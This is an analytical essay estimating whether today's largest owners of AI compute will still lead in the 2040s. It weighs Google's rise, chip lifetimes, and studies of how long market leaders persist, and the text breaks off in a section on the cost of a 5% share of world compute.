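*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts world electricity use at about 30,000 TWh a year, an average of roughly 3,400 GW. On the slow path, data centres would have a capacity of 1,400 GW and would use about two fifths of that electricity if they ran at full power all the time. The fast path would need about two and a half times as much electricity as the world uses now.

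Capacity could fall below the slow path if it stopped growing in 2031 or shrank after a financial crash. But if it stayed at the 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, today's 30 GW would still be only 8% of the total. Today's machines would make up a quarter of the total in 2045 only if growth stopped at 120 GW, a third of that forecast.

Measuring by power capacity also overstates how much today's machines would contribute, because they do less computation per watt than their successors. On the slow path, they would account for 2.1% of power capacity in 2045 but only about 0.2% of computing power.

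### How long the chips last

All these shares are calculated as if no chip is ever retired. Ho and colleagues estimate that a GPU is useful for about five years on average, which is within Epoch AI's range of three to six. Some chips fail, and owners replace others that still work because new ones do much more with the same electricity and space.

*GATE*'s figure of about 30% a year leads to a similar result. If the stock shrinks steadily at that rate, 22% of today's chips would be left after five years and about 0.3% in 2045. That would be roughly 0.1 GW out of 1,400 GW on the slow path.

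There is little evidence on how long chips last. *GATE* cites a single 2020 study for its rate, and five years is a rough estimate. Owners may also keep chips longer if new ones improve more slowly, as they do on the slow path. But even if chips lasted fifteen years, those sold by the end of 2025 would be out of use by about 2041.

Buyers need far more chips than the stock grows by, because they also have to replace old ones. On the slow path, if machines last five years, buyers would install about 340 GW in 2045, with about 210 GW replacing old machines and 130 GW adding to the stock. That year's purchases would be more than eleven times today's stock, and about a quarter of the machines running at the end of the year would be new. A firm that stopped buying would have no machines left after five years, however many it had owned.

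So on every path in the table, nearly all the machines of the 2040s are still to be bought. Today's owners may be the ones who buy them.

Today's owners of compute have already committed to heavy spending over the next few years, and some of their obligations run much longer. Al Bayan reports that about $1.3 trillion of the hyperscalers' commitments is for future leases. Meta has committed over $800 billion in total, a little under half of it for data-centre leases that have not started yet, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. Some of those leases will still be running in the 2050s. They give Meta places to put chips in the 2040s, but Meta will have to pay for the buildings even if it can no longer afford to fill them.

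## The argument from newcomers such as Google

People who expect different leaders in the 2040s usually argue from Google's history. The argument has three premises:

1. Buyers have yet to acquire almost all the compute of the 2040s.
2. Within a few decades, firms that did not exist at the start became the largest holders.
3. The next two decades will resemble the last few in the ways that matter.

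Forecasters should therefore not assume that today's leaders will still lead. That conclusion is modest, since it only rules out confidence, but people often draw a stronger one:

- At least one newcomer will be among the five largest holders.
- A newcomer will be the largest holder.
- None of today's leaders will matter.

Each of these claims is stronger than the one above it and needs better evidence.

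Most of the compute of 2045 has almost certainly not been bought yet, because today's machines would make up only a percent or two of capacity that year even if none wore out. But this supports the argument from newcomers less than it seems to. Nobody in 2005 had bought any of the AI chips that made up the stock of 2025 either, yet companies that already existed in 2005 went on to buy at least 71% of them.

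The last few years give a faster example. At the growth rate of 3.3 times a year that Emberson gives in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's stock grew about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, so buyers acquired seven eighths of the final stock in under two years. Over the same period the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% to 71%, by Epoch AI's estimate. They must have bought about 72% of the new compute:

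(0.71 × 8.1 − 0.63) ÷ (8.1 − 1) ≈ 0.72

Newcomers have a chance when nearly everything is still for sale, but the leaders are buying too. The argument therefore depends mostly on its other two premises.

### Where the argument comes from

In early 1998 Microsoft's software ran on about 90% of personal computers. When asked which challenge he feared most, Bill Gates replied, "I fear someone in a garage who is devising something completely new," according to *Googled*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Ken Auletta's book about Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google that September and worked from a garage in California.

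Gates was right about where the threat to Microsoft would come from, and Google went on to beat Microsoft in web search. But Microsoft was still the second-largest owner of AI compute at the end of 2025, with just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate.

Axios, in *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025), makes a fuller version of the argument from the browser wars of the 1990s. Netscape started the market and had a spectacular stock-market launch in 1995. Microsoft then built Internet Explorer into Windows and overtook Netscape. Internet Explorer later lost ground to rivals such as Mozilla, and today Google's Chrome is by far the most popular browser. Yet Google did not exist in 1996 and 1997, when technology leaders already saw the browser as a great prize. Axios thinks there is a good chance that the company behind the winning chatbot does not exist yet either,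 although it accepts that the winner could be OpenAI or an established giant.

The browser wars are better evidence about software than about compute. Chrome came out in 2008, when Google was ten years old and rich from search, so the last browser war was between two large companies. A company can also lose a market and keep its computers. Microsoft lost its lead in browsers and failed in search and phones, but it kept building data centres.

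The Next Platform (2026), which covers large computer systems, argues that newer, cheaper platforms always undercut older ones, and that there is no reason Nvidia should escape what happened to IBM's mainframes. This argument is about who makes the machines, and a change in the leading maker might not change the leading owners. If cheaper chips undercut Nvidia's, Google and Amazon could be among the main winners, because they already design their own.

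In a LessWrong discussion from about 2020, *Are index funds still a good investment*, one participant said they would be quite surprised if none of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Tesla became a major player in AI. Another agreed, provided that transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did) arrived in 2028. But if it took until 2040, this participant would be mildly surprised to see any of the six close enough to the cutting edge to be major players.

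A third participant thought that technology giants had stopped dropping out of the leading group, and pointed out that Microsoft had fared much better after Google's rise than IBM had after Microsoft's. This participant expected new giants by 2040, but would be surprised if all the existing trillion-dollar companies had become irrelevant by then.

Nobody in the exchange offered data on how often leading companies lose their position. The list of six has held up fairly well so far. It includes OpenAI and four of the five largest owners of AI compute, but leaves out Oracle, Anthropic and xAI.

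The prediction about the cutting edge also matters less for compute than it may seem, because a company that falls behind in research can keep a very large fleet by renting it to the companies that are ahead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the AI labs inside Google and Meta as apparently much more advanced than those inside Microsoft and Amazon, but Microsoft owned more AI compute than Meta.

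### From four computers to a quarter of the world's AI compute

Google started with very little hardware. Coding Horror's *Google Hardware circa 1999* lists the equipment described on an archived Google page: four computers with ten processors and 1.8 gigabytes of memory between them. Some of the disks sat in a case made of Duplo bricks.

Google's search engine ran on 112 machines in 1999 when the company ordered 1,680 more, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google*. At about $110,000 for every 80 servers, the order cost around $2.3 million.

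*Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) gave a later count from inside the company. Google then became secretive, and later figures come from outsiders. Pingdom (2009), a website-monitoring company, collected several, including one for 2007 from the research firm Gartner. *Google Uses About 900,000 Servers* (Miller, 2011) reports an estimate that the researcher Jonathan Koomey based on Google's electricity use.

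| Year | Google's servers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 112, with 1,680 on order | Data Center Knowledge |
| 2003 | over 15,000 | Barroso and colleagues |
| 2006 | about 450,000 | Pingdom |
| 2007 | about 1 million | Pingdom |
| 2010 | about 900,000 | Miller |

Google probably did not shrink after 2007. It is more likely that Gartner's figure was too high.

Server counts also understate the growth in capacity. In 2014 Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, guessed that three or four current servers had as much compute and storage as all 1,680 from the 1999 order. AIwire (2014), which quotes him, puts Google's fleet at well over a million machines. Taking one million servers, and 3.5 of them as equal to the whole order, Google's capacity grew by a factor of about 286,000 in fifteen years, or 2.3 times a year:

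1,000,000 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 286,000 ≈ 2.3<sup>15</sup>

Another Google engineer, Jeff Dean, gave a lower figure in 2009. According to Labnol's *Single Google Query uses 1000 Machines in 0.2 seconds*, he said that processing power had grown 1,000-fold since 1999, or about twofold a year. This is hard to reconcile with the server counts, which rose 8,000-fold, from 112 machines to 900,000, even before allowing for faster machines. Dean was talking about search, so he may have left out Google's other services. On either figure, Google grew much faster than the world's general-purpose computing capacity, which grew 61% a year up to 2007, according to Hilbert and López.

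Even so, Google's share of the world's computing was small. Pingdom estimated that Google had about 2% of all servers. Tom's Hardware's *Google Estimated to Have 900,000 Servers* reports Koomey's calculation that Google used less than 1% of the electricity that data centres consumed worldwide in 2010. The figures are compatible because Google's servers used less electricity than most.

By the end of 2025 Google had about 25% of the world's AI compute. This figure covers only AI chips, while the earlier figures cover ordinary servers, so the comparison does not show a 25-fold rise in Google's share of computing. Google had a small share of ordinary servers and later gained a large share of AI computing, which was new.

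Chips that Google designed itself, called TPUs, account for most of that part. Google began running AI on TPUs in 2015, long before most companies wanted AI chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs were equal to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Google also owned Nvidia chips equal to 1.2 million H100s, so even the low estimate would probably put it ahead of Microsoft. With the Nvidia chips alone, Google would have been roughly level with Oracle, although without TPUs it would presumably have bought more of them.

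### What let Google grow

Search can run on cheap hardware. Google split its index of the web into pieces and kept copies of each piece on many ordinary PCs. The software sent each query to one PC for each piece, and switched to another copy if a PC failed.

Barroso and colleagues compare server prices from around 2002. A rack with 176 processors in PC-type servers cost about $278,000, while a single high-end server with eight similar processors cost about $758,000. The high-end server therefore cost about 60 times as much per processor. Much of the extra money paid for reliability and fast internal connections, which Google's software made unnecessary.

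Google also expected to replace its servers within two or three years, because newer ones were so much faster. An older company's existing machines therefore gave it little advantage.

Google paid for its expansion with advertising. It began selling advertisements next to its search results in 2000, and its revenue grew from about $19 million that year to about $3.2 billion in 2004. More searches brought in more advertising money, which Google spent on more servers.

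Web search was also a new use for computing, and it needed more and more machines. Dean said the number of searches had grown 1,000-fold in ten years. A single search used about 1,000 machines by 2009, up from 12 before Google moved its whole index from disks into memory.

The premise that the future will resemble the past depends on whether newcomers can still find openings like these, and some still exist. A start-up can rent AI chips by the hour, so it can begin without buying hardware. Revenue can also grow faster than Google's did. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $81 billion between the start of 2026 and October. Newcomers were also the first to bring chatbots, a new use for computing, to the public.

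But reaching a large scale has become far more expensive. *Capital and industry*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the cost of compute already shuts out almost all potential entrants, and estimates that a 5 GW site for a single AI company would cost about $200 billion.

Newcomers also depend more on their competitors than Google did. Gans discusses the economist David Teece's framework, in which an inventor profits only if others cannot easily copy the invention and nobody else controls something the inventor needs. In 1999 Google needed PCs, which many firms sold. Anthropic needs chips and customers, and gets many of both through Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic calls these companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales through their clouds provided 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times'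 *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships drive* (2026).

The premise is only partly right. It is easier than ever to start, but a newcomer that wants to become one of the largest owners of computing power needs much more money and more help from its rivals than Google did.

### Changing the window

Whether the largest owners of AI compute are firms that did not exist at the starting date depends heavily on the date chosen. Of the five largest, Microsoft was founded in 1975, Oracle in 1977, Amazon in 1994, Google in 1998 and Meta in 2004. The table compares periods with different starting dates, all ending at the end of 2025.

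| Start of window | Top-five owners founded within it | Is the largest owner one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | all five | yes |
| 1990 | Amazon, Google, Meta | yes |
| 1995 | Google, Meta | yes |
| 2000 | Meta | no |
| 2005 | none | no |

The 2040s are only about 13 to 23 years away. Windows of that length ending in 2025 start between 2002 and 2012. Of the five largest owners of computing power, only Meta was founded in any of these windows, and those starting after February 2004 exclude it too. The argument sounds strongest with a window of about thirty years, which is just long enough to include Google's founding.

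A newcomer may not need thirty years to reach first place. Google may have led well before 2025, but good figures on who owns AI chips go back only a few years. In 2013 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said that Microsoft had over a million servers and that Google had more. That suggests Google was among the largest holders of computing power, and perhaps the largest, within fifteen years of its founding. A company founded in 2027 that grew as quickly could reach a similar position by 2042.

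The result for 2005 is also sensitive to small changes. CoreWeave, which started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, owned about 0.85 million H100e at the end of 2025. Oracle, in fifth place, had roughly 1.1 million. If CoreWeave had owned about 250,000 more, just over 1% of the world total, the window from 2005 would have contained a newcomer. xAI, founded in 2023, already had 0.55 million.

### Old firms that are new to compute

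Founding dates may be the wrong test of whether today's largest holders of compute will keep their places. Any firm that rises from a negligible share should count, whatever its age.

By that standard the window from 2005 looks very different. Meta and Oracle both count as newcomers to compute, and Amazon probably does too, although no ranking of the largest holders in 2005 exists to confirm this. In 2005 Meta, then called Facebook, was a website for students. Oracle mainly sold software that customers ran on their own machines. Amazon had servers for its online shop but did not start renting them out by the hour until 2006.

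Google and Microsoft, by contrast, already ran large internet services in 2005, and they were the two largest owners of AI compute twenty years later. Their shares of the world's computing were small in 2005, as were everyone else's.

Whether SpaceX counts as a newcomer depends on the definition. It was founded in 2002, so it does not count by founding date in a window that starts in 2005. But it was a rocket company with little compute until it bought xAI. Epoch AI estimates that its largest data centre has since reached 1.5 million H100e, more than Oracle's whole fleet at the end of 2025. A similar newcomer in the 2040s could be a large existing company not known for computing, such as an energy company or a carmaker.

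The argument is more plausible but less dramatic if old firms count as newcomers. A rich company that decides to buy a lot of chips can change the ranking, as can the newcomer people usually picture, a startup run by two people in a garage.

### The largest users

Newcomers have done much better as users of compute than as owners. Of the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. Together these three used about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 22% of all running AI compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

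OpenAI was probably the largest user of the five, though Epoch AI's estimates put it only narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind. Google as a whole used more than OpenAI, including search, advertising and its other internal work. A newcomer therefore ranked first only if DeepMind is counted separately from the rest of Google.

A company that succeeds as a user of computing power does not necessarily become an owner of it. Figures in the Hindustan Times imply that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $269 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Those payments help the three companies pay for more chips, so a newcomer's rapid rise as a user can strengthen the established owners.

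OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning chips, according to Epoch AI. Together they raised $217 billion from investors in the first nine months of 2026, but the five hyperscalers spent $230 billion in the third quarter alone, by Understanding AI's count.

The table applies the three stronger claims to the period from 2005 to 2025.

| Claim | Owners, by founding date | Owners, by share of compute in 2005 | Frontier developers, as users |
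|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer is in the top five | false | true (Meta, Oracle, probably Amazon) | true (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI) |
| A newcomer is first | false | false (Google led) | uncertain (OpenAI or Google) |
| No earlier leader matters | false | false | false |

Forecasters have good reason to expect at least one newcomer among the five largest holders of computing power by the 2040s. This claim is the best supported. It fails only under the strictest definition, and then only by a small margin.

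A newcomer could hold the most computing power in the 2040s, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Google is the main example, but it was already a major holder of computing power by 2005.

Google's history counts against the claim that none of today's leaders will matter. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon existed before Google, and they were still among the five largest owners of AI compute 27 years after it was founded. IBM is a better example of a leader that lost its place, but one company's decline is not enough to show that all five of today's leaders will lose theirs.

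### Hindsight

A common objection is that people choose Google as an example because they know it succeeded, and leave out the other start-ups of the late 1990s, most of which no longer exist. In 1998 an observer trying to name the future leader in web search would more likely have chosen Yahoo or AltaVista. Excite, another search company, reportedly turned down a chance to buy Google for about $1 million in 1999.

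The objection is right that any particular start-up has a tiny chance of becoming the next Google. But the argument only needs one of them to succeed. Suppose that 1,000 start-ups each have a 1 in 2,000 chance, and that their fortunes are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 39%

These numbers are invented, but they show why it can be reasonable to expect a newcomer without being able to name it. Axios describes venture capital similarly, with investors backing many companies that will fail in the hope of owning part of one that becomes as profitable as Google.

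To avoid hindsight, a participant in the LessWrong discussion asked which companies a well-informed investor would have chosen in 2008 for the coming demand for electric cars and solar power. He guessed Toyota or Honda for the cars, and for solar power Evergreen Solar, which became worthless. Another participant replied that Tesla would have been on the list by about 2010. An investor who was right about both technologies could still have missed the main winner. This is a reason to doubt any list of leaders for the 2040s, including a list of promising start-ups.

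Hindsight causes more bias in the choice of industry and dates. Someone who already knows about Google will naturally pick computing and start in the late 1990s. Fixing the length of the window in advance helps, but there have been only two separate twenty-year periods since 1985. Google and Amazon both appeared in the first, and none of today's five largest owners appeared in the second. Two periods are far too few to estimate how often newcomers reach the top, so a better estimate has to include other industries.

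### When leaders buy newcomers

A successful newcomer can also be missing from the ranking because a leader has bought it. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the end of 2025 it was the second-largest user of compute among the five frontier developers. If it had stayed independent and grown as fast, it would be one of the best examples of a newcomer's rise, though it might have grown more slowly because it would have had to pay for its own compute.

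For a forecast of who holds compute, it makes sense to count DeepMind as part of Google, because Google owns the chips and decides how many DeepMind gets. Acquisitions like Google's purchase of DeepMind are one way leaders stay ahead, so they make it less likely that an independent newcomer will come first. But they do not always help the existing leaders, since SpaceX was itself new to large-scale computing when it bought xAI.

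Buying part of a newcomer is more common now. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that the technology giants' growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are a hedge in case their own AI work falls behind. He notes that none of the stakes gives control. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, roughly 9%, would give Amazon part of the profit if Anthropic overtook it, but would not stop Anthropic from becoming a larger holder of compute.

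The leading newcomers have become very difficult to buy outright. Anthropic was about to list its shares in November 2026 at a value of more than $1 trillion, about what the world spends on AI chips and data centres in a year. A crash could make such companies affordable again. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that, unless regulators act first, dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those that followed the railway booms.

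## How long leading firms have stayed in front

Base rates, meaning the frequency of an outcome across many similar cases, are a better guide to how long leaders last than Google's rise alone. Studies that followed leading firms and brands in dozens of industries for 15 to 89 years suggest that a market leader has roughly a 40% to 70% chance of still being first after 20 years.

### Chandler and Schumpeter

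The business historian Alfred Chandler thought leading firms tend to last. In *Scale and Scope* (1990), he credited their success to early investment in large factories and in enough staff to run them. High output lowered their costs, and experience lowered them further. A later rival had to build on the same scale while still learning.

The firms that gain this advantage need not be the ones that invent the product. Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The early market leaders did much better, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

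The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected leading firms to fall through what he called creative destruction, in which a rival brings a better or cheaper product and the leader's factories and experience lose much of their value. There is recent evidence that this still happens. In *Measuring Creative Destruction*, Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026) compared companies' descriptions of their own technology with other firms' patents. Companies more exposed to other firms' inventions later lost profits, revenue and staff.

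Both men could be right about different firms, so it is useful to ask how often each outcome occurs. But a firm that leads for 20 years can count as evidence for either view, because neither man said how long a lead should last.

### How long a lead lasts by chance

In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, Sutton (2007) calculated a benchmark for how long leaders would last if no firm had a lasting advantage. The figures below come from his 2004 working paper on the same data.

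Sutton's benchmark is a random walk. Chance moves the market shares of the leader and its rival up or down each year, and a gap between them that has just narrowed is as likely to widen again as to narrow further. Such a gap should tend to widen again if Chandler is right and to keep narrowing if Schumpeter is right.

Leads can last surprisingly long by chance alone. Suppose two firms start level and their shares follow a random walk for 20 years. There is a 50% chance that one of them leads throughout the last ten years, although neither is better than the other.

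To apply the benchmark to real firms, Sutton needed to know how much shares normally move. He found that the variance of the yearly change rises in proportion to the share itself. A firm with 40% of a market therefore has yearly changes about twice as large, in percentage points, as a firm with 10%, but only half as large relative to its size. His explanation is that a big firm sells many products, whose good and bad years partly cancel out. Taking square roots of the shares makes the yearly movements about equally large for every firm, so he measured the leader's advantage as:

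gap = (√leader's share − √rival's share) ÷ (σ × √2)

Here σ is the typical yearly movement in the square root of a share in that industry. Suppose the leader has 25%, the runner-up has 16% and σ is 0.015, so the leader's share typically moves by 1.5 percentage points a year. The gap is about 4.7, and the standard formula for a random walk gives a 29% chance that the runner-up overtakes at some point within 20 years. The chance that it is ahead at the end of 20 years is half that, because the old leader may have retaken the lead.

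Sutton's data cover 45 narrowly defined Japanese manufacturing industries, including beer, lifts, cars and photocopiers, from 1974 to 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there, with only one involving leading firms in the whole period. The table shows how many runners-up had overtaken the leader, counting from the fifth year of the data.

| Years elapsed | Leaders overtaken | Expected by chance | 95% interval |
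|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

After 15 years, runners-up had overtaken a quarter fewer leaders than the random walk predicts. The whole difference arose after the fifth year. Runners-up overtook only two more leaders in the next ten years, while the random walk predicts six or seven.

This is weak evidence for Chandler. Eleven is within the range that chance could produce, and the result fell outside that range for only two of the four starting years Sutton tried. He also tested 18 industries in which the two leading firms had drawn level. In the second half of the years that followed, a random walk would have produced nine further changes of lead, but he found five. A result that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

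Chance also explains most of the persistence. Of the 45 leaders, 34 stayed ahead of their runners-up, but about 30 would have done so even if their existing share had been their only advantage. Staying ahead for a long time is therefore poor evidence that a firm has a special strength.

New technology did not reliably bring new leaders. Cash registers went from electromechanical to electronic machines and then to networked computers, and the lead changed repeatedly. Margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but rivals copied every success and market shares hardly changed. In beer, years of novel packaging had little effect, but Asahi's dry beer then took the company from fourth place to second because its competitors were slow to respond. Sutton concluded that no single mechanism explained these patterns and that a different set of industries might give a different average.

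No firm that entered during the period overtook a leader in any of the 45 industries. That counts against the argument that newcomers will overtake today's leaders, though most of these markets were far more mature than AI computing.

### American brands

Turnover looks higher among American consumer brands. Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, searched old business records for the leading brand in 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half of the leaders to lose first place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the type of product. Brands led longest in food and household supplies, and for less time in clothing and durable goods.

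*The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, published in strategy+business, checked which brands led in each of seven years: 1921, 1962, 1982, 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. From one of these years to the next, the leader stayed the same in 66% of cases. A different brand had taken over in about 30%, and a former leader had returned in 4%.

The 4% makes comebacks look rarer than they were because it includes leaders that kept their place. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* reports that 330 of 500 leaders stayed in first place and that there were 18 returns. A former leader therefore regained first place in about 11% of the 170 changes, which is still low. In separate quarterly data from 2003 to 2008, many brands lost the lead briefly, but few regained it after more than three quarters.

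These figures are not directly comparable with Sutton's. Brands may change places more often than firms, because a company can lose the lead with one brand and regain it with another. On the other hand, the researchers dropped products that had gone out of fashion, such as typewriters and fountain pens. The leader in typewriters may have kept its place to the end, but by then its market had almost disappeared. IBM had a similar problem with mainframes.

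### The largest companies since 1917

Surviving among the largest companies is easier than staying first, and it is closer to the question of whether today's big owners will still matter. Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025), in *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, compared *Fortune* magazine's lists of the largest American companies by sales. They took the top 388 manufacturing and mining firms of 1955 and looked for them among the 388 on the 2018 list:

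- 21% were still there.
- Another 21% belonged to a company on the list that had acquired them.
- Another 22% had gone to foreign buyers, which the list excludes.

The acquisitions are hard to classify because some buyers wanted a strong business while others took over a failing one, as when U.S. Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy. Turnover was slightly higher in retail and wholesale, where only nine of the 50 largest companies of the mid-1950s were still in the top 50 in 2018.

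Ma and colleagues also found that firms founded between 1880 and 1920 dominate the lists of the largest industrial companies in 1917, 1955 and 2018, and that the median age rose from 30 to 57 to 98. But the firms on the lists changed a great deal. Of the 388 in 2018, 137 came from that generation, and only 50 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955. The other 87, such as Xerox and Harley-Davidson, were not yet large enough in 1955.

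Chandler was therefore right that the generation as a whole would stay in front, although most of its firms lost their lead, as Schumpeter's view predicts. Oracle similarly rose late in compute, and other existing companies could follow.

Ma and colleagues think the generation lasted because a new way of producing on a large scale became affordable at the end of the nineteenth century, and its early users kept learning. They found a similar generation in Germany but not in Britain, where Chandler thought firms had been slower to invest. They also found none in American retail, where later entrants seem to have caught up more easily. The largest service companies, which include technology firms, had a median age of only 43 in 2018. The narrator of a Chicago Booth video says it will take time to know whether these companies become another lasting generation.

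### Concentration rose while the leaders changed

Over the same century, large companies as a group gained share. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 that count the corporations in each size band. It fits a curve within each band to estimate the share held by the largest 1% and 0.1%.

| | Early 1930s | 2018 |
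|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% of corporations, share of assets | 70% | 97% |
| Largest 0.1% of corporations, share of assets | 47% | 88% |

The top 0.1% includes more firms when the number of corporations grows, but Kwon and colleagues found similar trends when they followed a fixed number of firms. Concentration rose fastest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

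Unlike the tax statistics, *Fortune*'s lists name companies, so they show which ones left the top group. Between 1955 and 2018, large firms increased their share of the economy, while nearly four fifths of the leading industrial companies dropped off the list.

### Has turnover fallen since 2000?

In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) measured how often one of the four largest firms by sales in an American industry dropped out of the top four. This happened increasingly often for several decades after 1970, then much less often after 2000. Michel, summarizing the research, reports the same reversal among the 100 largest firms.

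Part of the reason may be that fewer start-ups are growing quickly enough to catch the leaders. *Where Has All The Skewness Gone?* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2015) found that the United States had fewer fast-growing young firms after 2000.

Golder and colleagues found the opposite trend, with leading brands keeping their lead for much less time in recent eras than in earlier ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Golder's data go back to 1921, so if turnover rose through most of the twentieth century and fell only after 2000, recent eras could still look unstable by comparison. The researchers also added nearly 50 categories of new technology products, which may have raised turnover in the later years.

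Economists who accept that turnover has fallen since 2000 disagree about why. Some blame economies of scale. In a 2022 version of their paper, Kwon and colleagues favoured stronger economies of scale as an explanation for the long rise in concentration. Others, including Thomas Philippon, put more weight on weak competition policy, which lets leaders buy rivals or keep them out. Recent policy can't easily explain a century of rising concentration, but it could have caused the fall in turnover, which is much newer.

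Bessen and colleagues blame the fall in turnover among leading firms on software that large companies write for themselves. *Declining Industrial Disruption*, their 2021 summary, reports that the gap between leading firms and the next tier widened in software investment as firms such as Walmart and Amazon built their own systems for managing stock and deliveries. The gap did not widen in mergers, scale, research spending or lobbying. Quartz explains that rivals could not buy these systems, so the benefits did not spread as those of most technologies do. Google's TPUs are a close parallel, because for about a decade Google was the only company that could own them.

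This is reasonable evidence that a merger boom was not the main cause, but it does not entirely rule out a role for competition policy, because a dominant firm can exclude rivals through contracts or pricing without buying them.

Measurement may also explain part of the fall. Ma and colleagues note that the number of American companies on the stock market halved between the 1990s and the 2010s. A study that relied on stock-market data would miss a private company that overtook a leader. The results also depend on how industries are defined. If statisticians classify Amazon as a retailer, its success in cloud computing does not count as displacing a software company.

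### A rough range for 20 years

The studies cover different periods, but a simple formula converts them to 20 years. If a fraction s of leaders last t years and they fall at a steady rate, then:

fraction lasting 20 years = s<sup>20/t</sup>

| What lasted | Result | Equivalent over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| First place over the runner-up, Japan (Sutton) | 76% after 15 years | 69% |
| First place, US brands (Golder and colleagues) | half after 12 to 52 years | 31–77% |
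| Place in the top 388, US industry (Ma and colleagues) | 21% after 63 years | 61% |
| The same, counting acquired firms | 42% after 63 years | 76% |
| Place in the top 50, US retail and wholesale (Ma and colleagues) | 18% after about 63 years | 58% |

An earlier study by Golder's team gives a figure near the middle. *Don't Cry for Coca-Cola*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that more than 95% of leading brands keep first place from one year to the next, but about half lose it over a couple of decades. Small yearly differences compound, so a brand with a 95% chance of keeping first place each year has only a 36% chance of holding it for 20 years, while one with a 98% chance each year has a 67% chance.

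The assumption of a steady rate is probably wrong. In Sutton's data, most of the leaders that fell did so within five years, presumably because their leads were small. If that is typical, the 63-year figures overstate survival over the first 20 years. Sutton's 69% may be slightly too low for the same reason, although it ignores leaders overtaken by a firm other than the runner-up.

A range of 40% to 70% seems fair for a leader's chance of keeping first place. It leaves out the extremes of Golder's results, which come from particular eras and types of product. A leader far ahead of second place belongs near the top of the range.

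None of these studies gives a 20-year rate for staying in the top five. It must be higher than the rate for staying first, since a leader can fall several places and still be in the top five. But even if each of today's five largest owners of compute had an 80% chance of staying in the top five, independently of the others, the chance of all five staying would be only about a third (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33).

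### Why compute may differ

Companies buy compute to do other work, so a firm can lose its lead because its own board decides to spend less, whereas a beer brand loses its lead when drinkers choose another beer. Spending less can be sensible, for example if renting becomes cheaper than owning. Large holdings may therefore be less stable than Sutton's rule implies. A brewer's products have good and bad years at different times, but one cut to a capital budget affects the whole fleet. Google has some protection because its search or cloud customers can use capacity that its AI lab does not need.

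Total computing power is also growing much faster than any market in these studies, which makes large changes in share easier. Golder and colleagues found that leading brands lose first place more often when the economy is growing quickly, although growth in a national boom is far slower than growth in the stock of AI chips, which tripled in 2025.

Ma and colleagues' economic model suggests that late entrants benefit from fast market growth. In a version with such growth from 1860 to 1970 instead of the new production technology, the most common birth decade among the top firms of 2018 was the 1960s, just before growth slowed. If growth in compute slows in the 2030s, companies that start buying heavily shortly before then may be better placed than the precedent of 1900 implies. So far, though, the largest owners have gained share during the boom.

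Those owners pay for much of their compute with money from advertising, online shopping and business software. Meta could fall behind in AI and still afford a huge amount of compute, while Google could succeed in AI but have to cut back if it lost its search advertising. How long they lead in compute therefore depends partly on how long their other businesses stay profitable. Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* studied the 1,000 largest American manufacturers of 1950 and 1972. It found lasting differences in profitability, and the most profitable firms tended to have high market shares and distinctive products. Gschwandtner's *Profit Persistence in the “Very” Long Run* (2004) found that profits also persisted among 72 companies that later disappeared, though less strongly than among 85 that survived from 1950 to 1999.

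Fast growth makes it easier to overtake the leader, while profits from other markets help the leader keep buying compute. It is hard to judge which effect is larger, so the chance that the largest owner of compute is still first after 20 years should be given a wider range, perhaps 30% to 75%.

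## What a new large holder of compute would need

A newcomer with 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have owned about as much as Oracle, the fifth-largest owner. That share would have cost between $23 billion and $30 billion. Two years earlier it would have cost $10 billion or less, and by the end of 2027 it will probably cost $75 billion to $100 billion.

### The price of 5%

The price of a share depends on how much compute exists and what each unit costs:

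price = 5% × world stock × cost per H100e
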